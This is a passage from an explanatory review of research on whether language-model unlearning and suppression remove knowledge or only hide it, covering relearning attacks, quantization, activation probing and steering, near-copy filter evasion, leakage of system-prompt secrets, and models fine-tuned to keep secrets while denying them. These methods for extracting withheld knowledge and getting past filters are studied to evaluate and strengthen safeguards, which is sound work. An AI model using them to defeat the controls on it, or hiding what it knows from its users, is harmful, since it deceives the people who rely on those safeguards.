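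Deeb and Roger got a different result with invented facts. They made up names and birth years, taught them to the model by fine-tuning, and then applied unlearning. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but below 35 per cent for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. That is close to guessing, since a model that had never seen the birth years scored at most 31.2 per cent after training on *T*. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. If so, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts before unlearning them may overstate how well a method works on knowledge from the original training.

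The birthdays also provide the cleanest check that *T* reveals nothing about *V*. The same check is hard to run on twentieth-century history, because any capable language model has been trained on text about it. For the historical facts, the independence of *T* and *V* depends more on how well the researchers chose the questions.

A low recovery rate would not prove removal. An unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that releasing the *T* facts left the *V* facts hidden. To check whether the test could detect selective hiding, Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, the successive stages through which it processes text. They then ran unlearning on only the second half, while training the model to keep other birthdays of the same kind. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35 per cent, though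 the first half of the model still held them. Training on *T* raised it to 83 per cent. The test therefore worked in one difficult case, but more natural forms of hiding might still go undetected. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into parts that reveal nothing about each other.

### A few steps of further training

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a wider comparison, covering eight unlearning methods, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied each method to a version of Llama 3 8B to remove knowledge measured by the biology questions in WMDP, then tried to restore it by changing the model's weights or activations. The fine-tuning runs used at most 128 examples and 16 updates to the weights.

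The table shows four of the eight methods. Guessing would score about 25 per cent on the biology questions. The last column gives scores from a test of longer written answers, which indicates whether the model can still write fluently.

| Version of the model | Biology accuracy | Biology accuracy after the most effective tampering | Written answers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 71% | 7.8 |
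| RMU | 26% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 36% | 1.2 |

For six of the eight methods, a single update raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. Tamper attack resistance was much harder to undo, and only one of nine fine-tuning attempts raised the model's score by more than 10 points. But the model could barely write fluently, so its resistance is weak evidence about whether anyone can remove knowledge from a model and keep it useful.

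This experiment controls less carefully for re-teaching than Deeb and Roger's. Some of the fine-tuning used biology papers, including some from the collection that the unlearning targeted, so part of the recovered accuracy may have come from new learning. A single update on 64 examples seems unlikely to teach that much biology, though it could strengthen related knowledge that the model was supposed to keep.

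Experiments with unrelated training data make re-teaching a less plausible explanation for the recovered knowledge. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) applied five common unlearning methods to a smaller Llama model until it answered none of the targeted questions correctly. It reports that further training on 1,000 examples from a general instruction dataset brought back some of the targeted knowledge in most of the resulting models. Training on data from the same source as the forgotten facts had a larger effect, raising accuracy above 60 per cent in the worst case. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), reports that as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities of a model treated with RMU.

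These results also matter for hosted models, whose users cannot change the weights. Che and colleagues compared fine-tuning with five ways of searching for prompts that would draw out the knowledge. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompts in 64 of 65 versions of the model. When the UK AI Security Institute contributed prompt attacks that most of the team could not see, that number fell to 60. A provider can therefore use fine-tuning to make a cautious estimate of what users might extract, though the estimate will sometimes be too low.

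### Rounding the weights

Knowledge can also return without further training. Operators often quantize a model, which means storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) that quantization can undo unlearning.

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a limited number of levels. With *N* bits per weight, the gap between levels is

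Δ = max|*w*| ÷ 2^(*N*−1)

where max|*w*| is the size of the largest weight in the group. If the largest weight is 200, the gap is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.56 with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes one weight from 3 to 7. With 4 bits, both values round to 0, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, they round to about 3.1 and 6.3, so the change survives.

Unlearning usually makes small changes to the weights, because larger ones would damage the model's other abilities. Quantization rounds the weights, and coarse rounding can erase many of these changes, leaving a model very close to a rounded copy of the original. Zhang and colleagues found that models unlearned with methods designed to preserve other abilities retained on average 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after 4-bit quantization. Rounding to 8 bits, which is finer and should erase fewer of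 the changes, made little difference.

One test used the Harry Potter novels and scored how closely each model's continuation matched the real text. The unlearning method used here combined gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other text.

| Model | Match with the novels, full precision | Match after 4-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the novels | 99.8 | 85.3 |
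| Unlearned | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| Reference model, fine-tuned without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |

At full precision, the unlearned model scores almost the same as the reference model, which was not trained on the novels. After rounding, its score is much closer to the original model's. Rounding hardly changes the reference model's score, so it doesn't make a model produce passages from novels it wasn't trained on.

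This is especially clear evidence of concealment, because simple rounding uses only the unlearned weights, so any knowledge it recovers must already have been in them. If rounding failed to recover the knowledge, that would be much weaker evidence of deletion, because the knowledge would also stay hidden if unlearning had moved the weights further than the gap between rounding levels.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose larger changes, restricted to the parts of the model most involved in the targeted text. In a version of the Harry Potter test, this reduced the score after 4-bit quantization from 75.6 to 16.4. The damage to other abilities varied with the unlearning method, and in one combination the model's score on general-knowledge questions fell from 6.7 to zero. Where the remedy works, quantization no longer reveals the knowledge, but fine-tuning still might.

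### Reading the activations

Earlier researchers looked for deleted facts inside the model while it was producing an answer. A technique called the logit lens converts the activations at an intermediate layer into the words the model would favour if it stopped there. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) applied it to GPT-J, an open-weight model, after using an editing method to replace a known fact with the word "dummy", and repeated this for 587 facts.

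The supposedly deleted answer often became likely in the model's middle layers, then became less likely before the final layer. Patil and colleagues used this pattern to list possible answers. The right answer was on the list 38 per cent of the time when they allowed 20 guesses, and 18 per cent of the time when they allowed only one.

They allow several guesses because even an uncertain leak can do harm. A thief may have several attempts at a password, and a harasser can write to several possible addresses. Susan might reasonably object if a method reliably produced a list of ten telephone numbers that included hers. However, a list of 20 countries may contain the right one even if the model never learned the fact. The 38 per cent figure is good evidence of leakage, but how much of it reflects stored knowledge depends on how often such a list would be right by chance.

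Patil and colleagues also trained the intermediate layers to give uninformative readings, which reduced the success of these logit lens attacks from 38 to 2.4 per cent. But the model had not lost the deleted fact, and they still found it 28 per cent of the time when they reworded the questions and sampled the model's ordinary answers.

Probing with a trained classifier can detect more, but the classifier may learn the answers itself. If a researcher trains it on Susan's number and it later recognises the number, that is little evidence that the language model holds the number. Gekhman and colleagues used a classifier that ranked candidate answers based on the model's activations. To avoid teaching it the test answers, they trained it on about 2,000 questions and tested it on about 1,700 others, after checking that the training examples did not reveal those answers. They also trained it mostly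 on questions that the language model already answered correctly, so that it would learn how the model represents a correct answer, not new facts.

One of their test questions is who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and Google's Gemma model gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent and "Volvo" about 1 per cent. Pairing each of the two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's output probabilities ranked the correct answer above the wrong one in three of these pairs, while the classifier did so in all eight.

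These models had not undergone unlearning, which can make a probe miss facts. Deeb and Roger point out that probes get low accuracy on models treated with RMU, although cleverly written prompts can still draw out the knowledge. RMU disturbs the activations that a probe reads, so a probe may fail even when the model still holds the knowledge.

### Steering a model past its refusal

Another test is to change a model's activations while it runs. In June 2026, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues used this test in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* on models they had taught facts about 200 invented authors. They then trained each model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer for two of the authors (1 per cent). They did this in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish.

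When both the teaching and the unlearning were in English, one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, fell from 93 to 3 on English questions about the authors it was meant to forget. When the unlearning was in German, its score on those questions fell by only 17 points. A developer who tested only in German could therefore miss most of what the model could still answer in English.

The models could also hold facts they failed to express in a particular language. Before any unlearning, the Qwen model taught in English scored 11 on German questions. Telling it to reply in English raised the score by 61 points, which suggests that it could interpret the questions and had learned the answers but often failed to produce them in German.

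Unlearning seemed to interfere at a similar point. The activations before and after unlearning were close through the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the later layers, which prepare the model's output. To test whether this late change was hiding the answers, Xiang and colleagues took the model from before unlearning and made it forget a different group of authors. The resulting change in activations gave them a direction in which unlearning pushes the model. They subtracted that direction from the first unlearned model's activations while it answered questions.

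This restored about 50 per cent of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. The direction came from English questions about other authors, but it also recovered some answers in the other four languages. Random changes of the same size had a much weaker effect. The weights stayed the same and nobody supplied the missing answers, so this is strong evidence that the unlearned models still held them.

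The percentages are upper limits, because Xiang and colleagues chose the steering strength by checking which settings recovered most of the forgotten facts. They also used the model from before unlearning to find the steering direction. Someone with only the unlearned version might recover fewer facts.

The result also complicates Deeb and Roger's finding that facts added by fine-tuning can be easier to remove. Xiang and colleagues also added their facts by fine-tuning, and saw the same pattern with both gradient ascent and a gentler variant, negative preference optimisation. The two experiments used different facts, methods and tests, so their results don't directly conflict. But one test may miss a fact added by fine-tuning that another test would detect.

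### Comparing with a model that never saw the data

A recovery result is much easier to interpret when the same test is run on a model that never trained on the forgotten material. Suppose an unlearned model relearns Susan's number after 20 updates. If a model that had never seen the number needs 200, the difference suggests that something remained in the unlearned model's weights. If it also needs 20, the test gives no sign that unlearning left anything behind.

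Many evaluations don't compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten material. Yoon and colleagues note that TOFU, the benchmark that supplied Xiang and colleagues' invented authors, originally made this comparison. Several later papers used the same questions but dropped the retrained model, and counted a failure to reproduce the answer as success. WMDP has no retrained model for comparison because it targets a field of knowledge rather than a defined set of documents.

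Even a retrained model can be an imperfect reference. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tried to restore classifiers' ability to recognise a class after unlearning. Some unlearning methods had reduced accuracy on that class to zero, yet the ability could still be fully restored. But the same procedure also restored much of the ability in a model retrained without the class. According to the paper, this happened because the retrained model had kept useful representations from an earlier stage of training, which the retraining did not repeat.

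The paper concludes that this kind of limited retraining may not remove deeply encoded information. Alternatively, the restoration test may detect related knowledge that never depended on the deleted examples. A model that has read ten chemistry textbooks can quickly learn the contents of an eleventh it has never read. That model's learning speed is the baseline for judging whether unlearning removed the eleventh textbook from another model.

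### Methods designed to survive these tests

Some newer methods aim to make forgotten knowledge harder to recover. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that recovery is so easy because existing methods mostly change the dominant components of a model's internal representations, the ones that account for most of their variation. Further training easily restores these components. The paper's method, MCU, concentrates on the minor components, which proved harder to restore.

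MCU substantially reduced recovery compared with existing methods on Deeb and Roger's dataset of historical years and on the WMDP questions about biology and cybersecurity, while preserving performance on unrelated tasks. These tests are more demanding than invented biographies because the model learned the facts in its original training. The results are encouraging evidence that better unlearning is possible, but they don't show how much knowledge remains or whether rounding or steering would reveal it.

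*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) introduced another method, KUnBR, and evaluated it with Deeb and Roger's procedure of training on one group of facts and testing on another. In one example, models had to choose Julia Brown's birth year from four options. A model treated with gradient ascent chose the wrong year after unlearning and the right one after further training. The model treated with KUnBR did not give the right year either time. Successful unlearning would look like this, but a model can pick the right option from four by luck, and birth years resemble the facts that Deeb and Roger found easiest to remove.

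*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) offers a more informative comparison because it includes a model retrained without the forgotten facts, which concerned invented authors. The researchers fine-tuned several models on those facts and tracked how quickly the answers returned. Their method, DareU, resisted relearning better than gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation or training to say "I don't know", but less well than the retrained model, so it probably left some trace of the facts.

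A high unlearning score doesn't guarantee good results after researchers fine-tune the model on the forgotten facts. *BLADE* (2026) presents a method that scored 0.97 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability in one test on invented authors, compared with 0.83 for the next best, PDU. Both methods did worse after a single pass of this fine-tuning. The training supplied the answers, so the models would have recovered some of the facts even if the methods had removed every trace of them.

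A method may also pass a relearning test by making the model harder to train while leaving the knowledge in place. Deeb and Roger examined RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material to resist fine-tuning. By trying a wider range of training settings than they had used for other methods, they raised the treated model's accuracy to the level they got by fine-tuning the original model. A less thorough search might have made RepNoise look successful. People can keep trying new settings on an open-weight model for years after its release, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies they have downloaded.

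## Can withheld knowledge be obtained from a model's answers alone?

Users of a hosted model see only its replies. If they can't get Susan's number from those, suppression has prevented the harm from disclosure, even if the weights still contain it. But a reply can reveal information without stating it in the form a filter looks for, and so can several replies combined.

### Near copies

The simplest output filter searches each reply for the exact text the provider wants to withhold. If that text is "555-123-4567", the filter misses "555 123 4567" and the same number spelled out in words. A programmer can add these variants to the filter, but there are too many ways of writing the same thing to include them all.

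In 2022, GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, had an optional filter that blocked suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues found in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) that near copies still got through. Some differed from the original only in capitalisation, spacing or small errors. When Copilot was continuing code with French variable names, it reproduced a well-known function from the video game Quake with the variable names in French, and the filter didn't block it.

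Ippolito and colleagues then built a stricter filter for models whose training data they could search. If the model's next token would complete a run of ten tokens that was common in the training data, the filter made it choose a different token. The output became much less similar to the training text, but some close copies remained because the model could change one token and carry on as before. Without any filter, counting close copies as well as exact ones as much as doubled the amount of memorised text they found, though they warn that their similarity threshold may have misclassified some cases.

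Later work measured how likely a model is to produce any near copy of a passage. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) found that one Llama model continued a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly with a probability of 14.3 per cent. Two slightly altered continuations had probabilities of 14.8 and 6.7 per cent, so the chance of getting one of the three was 35.8 per cent. For some other passages, the chance of an exact copy was zero but the chance of a near copy was over 85 per cent, so an exact-match filter would not block those copies.

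A filter can also give information away through what it blocks. If it withholds a reply only when the reply contains Susan's number, someone who guessed the number can learn from a block that the guess was right. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a related problem with filters on training data. Some filters remove one item only if a second is present, which can let an outsider work out whether the second was in the training set.

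### Harmless answers that add up

Suppose a firm's payroll assistant refuses to state anyone's salary but will give averages. It tells a user that a department's five members earned an average of £40,000 before Susan joined, and that the six members now earn an average of £42,000. If nobody else's pay has changed, Susan earns 6 × 42,000 − 5 × 40,000, or £52,000. Neither answer contains that figure, so a filter that checks each reply for individual salaries lets both through.

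Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, argue that safety tests should therefore measure what a person learns from a whole conversation, not just whether any single reply is forbidden. If *p* is the person's confidence in the withheld answer beforehand and *p*′ is their confidence afterwards, the leakage is

*p*′ × log(*p*′ ÷ *p*)

In an experiment with multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, a second model became more confident in the withheld answers after reading the first model's replies to questions that each seemed harmless. Such a leak can be scored by how much it raises a person's confidence in a withheld answer and how confident the person ends up. A rise from 10 to 90 per cent scores 100 times higher than a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent, although both are ninefold, because the person ends up nearly sure.

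A provider can guarantee a limit on this leakage by sometimes refusing at random. Suppose the most revealing question would leak 2 units on average, and the provider will accept 0.5. It can then answer 25 per cent of the time (0.5 ÷ 2). If one person may ask ten such questions, and each answer's leakage is independent of the others, the limit falls to 0.05 units per question and the provider can answer only 2.5 per cent of the time. Honest users who ask the same questions are refused just as often.

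Glukhov and colleagues prove that any method with such a guarantee limits what honest users can learn, to the extent that they want the same information an attacker needs. How much honest users lose therefore depends heavily on the subject. Hardly any useful answer would help a stranger work out Susan's phone number, but much of ordinary chemistry could help someone with a dangerous project. The proof concerns methods that guarantee a limit in the worst case, and a provider that settles for making leaks rare can answer many more questions.

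### How avoiding a number reveals it

A model can also reveal a secret by avoiding it. Suppose its prompt tells it to keep the digit 7 private, and a user asks for fifty random digits. A model that ignored the secret would write 7 about five times. If the model instead never writes 7 and chooses evenly among the other nine digits, there is a 98 per cent chance that all nine appear at least once. The user can then identify 7 as the secret because it is the only digit missing, even though the model obeyed its instruction.

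Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested whether real models do something similar. They put a secret number of one, two, four or eight digits in the system prompts of eight hosted models and instructed the models never to reveal it, hint at it or encode it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then made ordinary requests, such as for twenty random two-digit numbers or a recipe with exact measurements. They repeated this with 1,000 secrets of each length and collected ten replies to each request. They trained small language models, which they call decoders, to predict the secret from the replies, and tested them on replies held back from training.

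They measured how strongly a model avoids its secret with the score

1 − *P*(secret) ÷ *P*(uniform)

*P*(secret) is the secret's share of the numbers of that length that the model writes, and *P*(uniform) is the share expected by chance. A two-digit secret would make up 1 per cent of the two-digit numbers by chance. If it makes up only 0.2 per cent, the score is 1 − 0.002 ÷ 0.01, or 0.8. A score of 1 means that the model never writes the secret, and 0 means that the secret appears as often as it would by chance. Fairoze and colleagues call this score "suppression", but it measures only how much the model avoids writing the secret.

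They measured leakage by the decoder's remaining uncertainty about the secret, in bits. Identifying one of 100 equally likely numbers takes log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, so a result of 6.64 means that the replies revealed nothing about the secret. Each bit below that halves the number of candidates. The table shows the lowest uncertainty for seven of the models when the secrets were two-digit numbers.

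| Model | Uncertainty left, in bits | Equivalent number of equally likely candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.06 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.94 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.09 | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 5.21 | 37 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.52 | 92 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.62 | 98 |

The best decoder's first guess at a two-digit secret was right every time for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. With four digits, it was right 82 per cent of the time for Opus and 44 per cent for Gemini. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano leaked nothing measurable at four digits or more. These figures come from the most revealing combination of request and decoder, so typical conversations would leak less. Answers to requests for lists of numbers leaked the most, and answers to open-ended requests leaked almost nothing about two-digit secrets.

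When the prompt contained other numbers of the same length, the decoders recovered only the protected one more often than chance. This is good evidence that the instruction to protect a number caused the leak. Across the eight models, those that avoided the secret more tended to leak more, but this correlation mostly reflects the difference between models that leak and models that don't. Opus avoided its secret slightly less than GPT-5.4 but leaked more.

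The researchers then changed the wording of the instruction. They used one decoder for each model, trained only on replies written under the standard wording. The table gives the percentage of digits each decoder guessed correctly for two-digit secrets, where chance is 10 per cent.

| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, formal confidentiality policy | 64% | 62% | 68% |
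| Standard | 43% | 42% | 70% |
| One short line | 5% | 17% | 69% |

For Opus and GPT-5.4, the more forceful the instruction, the easier the number was to infer. The decoder may have scored low on the short instruction partly because it hadn't trained on replies written under it. But it hadn't trained on replies written under the formal policy either, and it scored higher on those than on replies written under the wording it had trained on. The test used only ten secrets, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

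An exact-match filter can make a secret number easier to infer from a model's answers. To leak nothing, the model would have to write that number as often as any other, but the filter blocks every answer that contains it.

In another test, the researchers used real users' requests and deleted every digit from the replies. A decoder still identified Opus's one-digit secret 61 per cent of the time, so avoidance can't explain the whole leak, and the secret must also have affected the wording or layout. The researchers also tried to tell which of one user's stored memories had been in Opus's prompt when it wrote routine text such as emails. The decoder detected 64 per cent of the memories that were present but wrongly reported 32 per cent of those that weren't, so it is too unreliable to show much about any one memory.

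Secret words can leak in the same way. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and asked for a short story. When told to avoid anything associated with the word, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but it set the one whose secret was "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room. Someone who had read the other stories could have guessed the secret from the lighthouse's absence.

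Here, though, the stronger instruction protected the word well against someone with no idea what it was. Across seven models, a guesser with up to 20 attempts named the secret word for 45 of 210 stories when the models were told only not to reveal it, and for 2 when they were told to avoid every association with it. The stronger instruction protected the word poorly against someone choosing between two candidates. When the guesser had to say which of two stories written under that instruction had a given secret, it chose the wrong one about three-quarters of the time for several models, so anyone who knew this could reverse its answers and be right that often.

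### From the prompt to the weights

In these experiments on avoidance, the secret was in the prompt, where the model could use it for every word it wrote. Susan's number is one detail among billions in the weights, and a request for random numbers is unlikely to make the model use it. The researchers could also put thousands of secrets of their own choosing into prompts and see how the replies changed, but they would have to train many versions of the model to do the same for knowledge in the weights. Avoidance of a ten-digit number would also be very hard to detect, because even a long list of random ones would almost certainly omit it.

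The principle does carry over. If protecting a value changes the output in a way that depends on the value, the output contains information about it. Unlearning that makes the model less likely to output Susan's number than a random one might therefore expose her number to someone with a short list of candidates. The results apply most directly to a provider that writes her number into the system prompt to protect it. Keeping the number in a separate filter, where the model has no access to it, avoids that leak. Someone can still infer withheld knowledge by combining harmless answers, wherever that knowledge is stored.

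In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about weights. They trained models to use harmless secrets while denying that they knew them. One model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold". Another gave advice suited to a user of one gender but claimed not to know the user's gender. Both of these models had the secret in their weights. A third followed coded instructions in its prompt without revealing what they said.

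A smaller model then tried to guess each secret from the replies. The best methods had the secret-keeping model continue a text someone else had started, and they succeeded over 90 per cent of the time for the user's gender and the coded instructions. Random guessing would get the gender right half the time, and the guesser had five attempts at each instruction. The same methods mostly failed on the secret word, which training had strongly discouraged the model from writing. Some of these methods also need access that ordinary chat services may not offer, such as letting the model finish the user's message.

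These secrets came from one brief round of fine-tuning, so they may be easier to recover than knowledge that a commercial model has learned to withhold. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese open-weight models whose developers trained them to withhold politically sensitive facts, such as facts about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The researchers asked 90 questions covering more than 1,500 facts. One model revealed 26 per cent of the facts when simply asked each question ten times. After fine-tuning on unrelated examples of honesty, it revealed 73 per cent.

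Most users of a hosted model could not do that fine-tuning, so the 26 per cent is closer to what they could get by asking. The researchers favoured questions that a related model sometimes answered truthfully, so the figure would probably be lower for facts that a model always refuses to discuss. But changing only the prompt also brought out more of the facts, including in much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1.

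### What a provider can do about it

The provider of a hosted model can watch for suspicious patterns of requests, limit requests per account, and fix a filter when someone finds a gap. It can also use classifiers, separate models that sort requests and replies by meaning instead of searching for exact text.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested a sample of prompts from people deliberately trying to obtain forbidden material. About 14 per cent succeeded against a model with only safety training. Adding a classifier for requests reduced this to 2 per cent, and adding another for replies reduced it to 0.5 per cent. An improved version wrongly blocked about 1.74 per cent of traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service.

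A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), compared four systems by how many serious flaws testers found per thousand requests and how often each system refused real users in its first week. The most robust system first probes the model's activations, then passes doubtful cases to a second stage. A provider can therefore check what is happening inside the model, while users cannot. Determined people still sometimes get past safeguards like these.

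Monitoring helps less against the leaks that Fairoze and colleagues found, because the requests look ordinary. Training their decoder for Opus's four-digit secrets took 200,000 requests and about $5,000. An attacker could make those requests from their own account, then use the decoder against anyone whose assistant runs on the same model. The provider might notice so many requests. Replacing the model would also help, since a decoder trained on one model works only partly on another.

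Whether the remaining leaks are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does and how often people try, since even a rare leak becomes likely after enough attempts. Suppose people try 2,000 times a year to get Susan's phone number and 0.5 per cent of attempts succeed. Ten strangers then have it, which is a nuisance, but she can change her number. If those ten people got workable instructions for a weapon instead, they would still have the instructions after the filter was fixed.

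## Can knowledge be kept out of the weights, and at what cost?

Weights that never held a piece of knowledge cannot leak it. Developers can try to keep knowledge out of a model's weights by changing what the model trains on, controlling which weights learn the knowledge, or training a replacement model.

### Retraining without the data

Retraining from scratch without the pages that carry Susan's number is the strictest way to remove it, and researchers judge less compute-intensive methods against it. Every change requires a full training run. If requests like Susan's arrive each month, the provider must either retrain each month or save them up and keep running the old model in the meantime. The computing required also multiplies when customers need models with different knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of producing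 five such versions, and training each one separately took five times the computing of a single run.

### Training in separable parts

A developer can reduce the computation needed for retraining by planning for it. Suppose it divides the training text into 20 parts, trains a separate small model on each, and combines their predictions. To delete a page, it retrains only the model that used that page, which takes about 5 per cent of the original computation. This meets the strict definition of unlearning, which *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) calls "exact".

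How much retraining the developer avoids depends on where the copies are. If 300 pages with Susan's number fall at random among the 20 parts, the chance that a given part has none is 0.95³⁰⁰, or about one in five million. The developer would almost certainly have to retrain every part, unless it had found the copies beforehand and grouped them together.

Small models trained on separate parts are also weaker, because each must learn the language from a fraction of the text. Roland and colleagues saw this problem with DEMix, which gives each subject its own module and has no shared core. It did poorly when some subjects had much less text than others.

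In a more successful approach using a shared base, researchers trained a model with 800 million weights on general text, froze it, and trained a small add-on, called an adapter, for each of four specialised subjects. Without the virology adapter, the model had never trained on the virology collection. This version matched separately filtered models in the knowledge it kept and lacked, using the computation of only one run, and it resisted fine-tuning about as well. But with all four adapters on at once, the model did worse in every subject.

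### Filtering the data first

A developer who knows in advance what to leave out can filter the training data and avoid training the model twice. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how long the resulting ignorance lasts. They tried to keep a model from learning the answers to WMDP's biology questions, which are harmless proxies for dangerous knowledge.

Their pipeline had two stages:

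1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the target subjects. Software then searched every training document for these terms and immediately approved those with fewer than two, which were about 92 per cent of the main collection.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain the targeted knowledge. The pipeline discarded documents above a set threshold.

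The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model. The team trained one model on data filtered by the keyword list alone, which removed 8.4 per cent of documents from the main training stage and 9.4 per cent from a shorter final stage. They trained another model with the classifier added in the final stage, which reduced the share removed there to 5 per cent. All the models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones trained on as much text as the unfiltered one.

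A model could score 46 per cent on the original four-option test by always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that scored each answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

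The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text on the targeted subjects, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training throughout, while earlier safeguards added after training had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on targeted subjects.

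Ten thousand training steps took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run many thousands. O'Brien and colleagues argue that collecting good training text would be harder, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. This obstacle is smaller for subjects where someone has already published a suitable collection.

The researchers also tried adding false information about the subject, hoping that a model trained on it would be harder to teach than one that knew nothing about the subject. The false information gave no clear benefit and often raised the model's score. They suspect that the false documents still familiarised the model with biological vocabulary, which helped it guess.

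### Filtering by companies, and by the word

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its own experiment in August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models, one on ordinary data and the other on data from which a classifier had removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing would score 25. The share of above-chance accuracy that survived was

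(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 0.67

so filtering removed about a third of it. Scores on ordinary tests did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model knew so little about the subject that the experiment could not show much, and the team did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

One of their results shows how hard it is to choose a filter. A classifier built on a large model was the best at sorting artificial test documents, but when they used it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than a model trained with no filter.

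Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out only the tokens about medicine and kept the rest of each document. They tried two methods. The first lets the model read a medical phrase as context but doesn't train the model to predict it. The second also replaces the phrase with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

The largest model trained with placeholders, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was equivalent to reducing the computing only about thirtyfold. The placeholder model also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and in one free-form answer it described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew.

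Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as much medical text to bring the 1.8-billion-weight model back to the level of an unfiltered one as they needed for a model treated with RMU. They needed only 1.5 times as much for the model trained on document-filtered data, probably because document filtering had left more medical text in the training data. How well filtering withstands retraining therefore depends heavily on how much the filter misses.

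A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it doesn't understand, although people sometimes object that it can't. After identical refusal training, the model trained with placeholders refused health questions at twice the rate of an unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. It only had to recognise that a question was unfamiliar. But it was poor at telling one medical field from another, so a developer could not easily train it to refuse questions about one field and answer those about another.

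Some companies filter the training data of models they release. OpenAI wrote in the model card for its 2025 open-weight model that it had filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge (Fortune, 2025). But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered or how much computing the filtering used. When they do, outsiders can't tell how much the filtering contributed to gaps in a model's knowledge.

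### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Filtering depends on finding the unwanted text. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a method that lets the model train on that text but controls which weights it changes. During training, a gradient specifies how each weight should change to improve the model's prediction. The method blocks some of these changes depending on the data, so that text on a chosen subject alters only a chosen region of the model. The developer deletes that region after training.

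Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a version of this to remove biology from a model of 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of every layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For a sample of other articles, they switched off the reserved weights so that the model would learn to work without them. The remaining articles could change all the weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

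They then fine-tuned this model and three others on a mixture of biology and other text until each matched an ordinary model's performance on biology.

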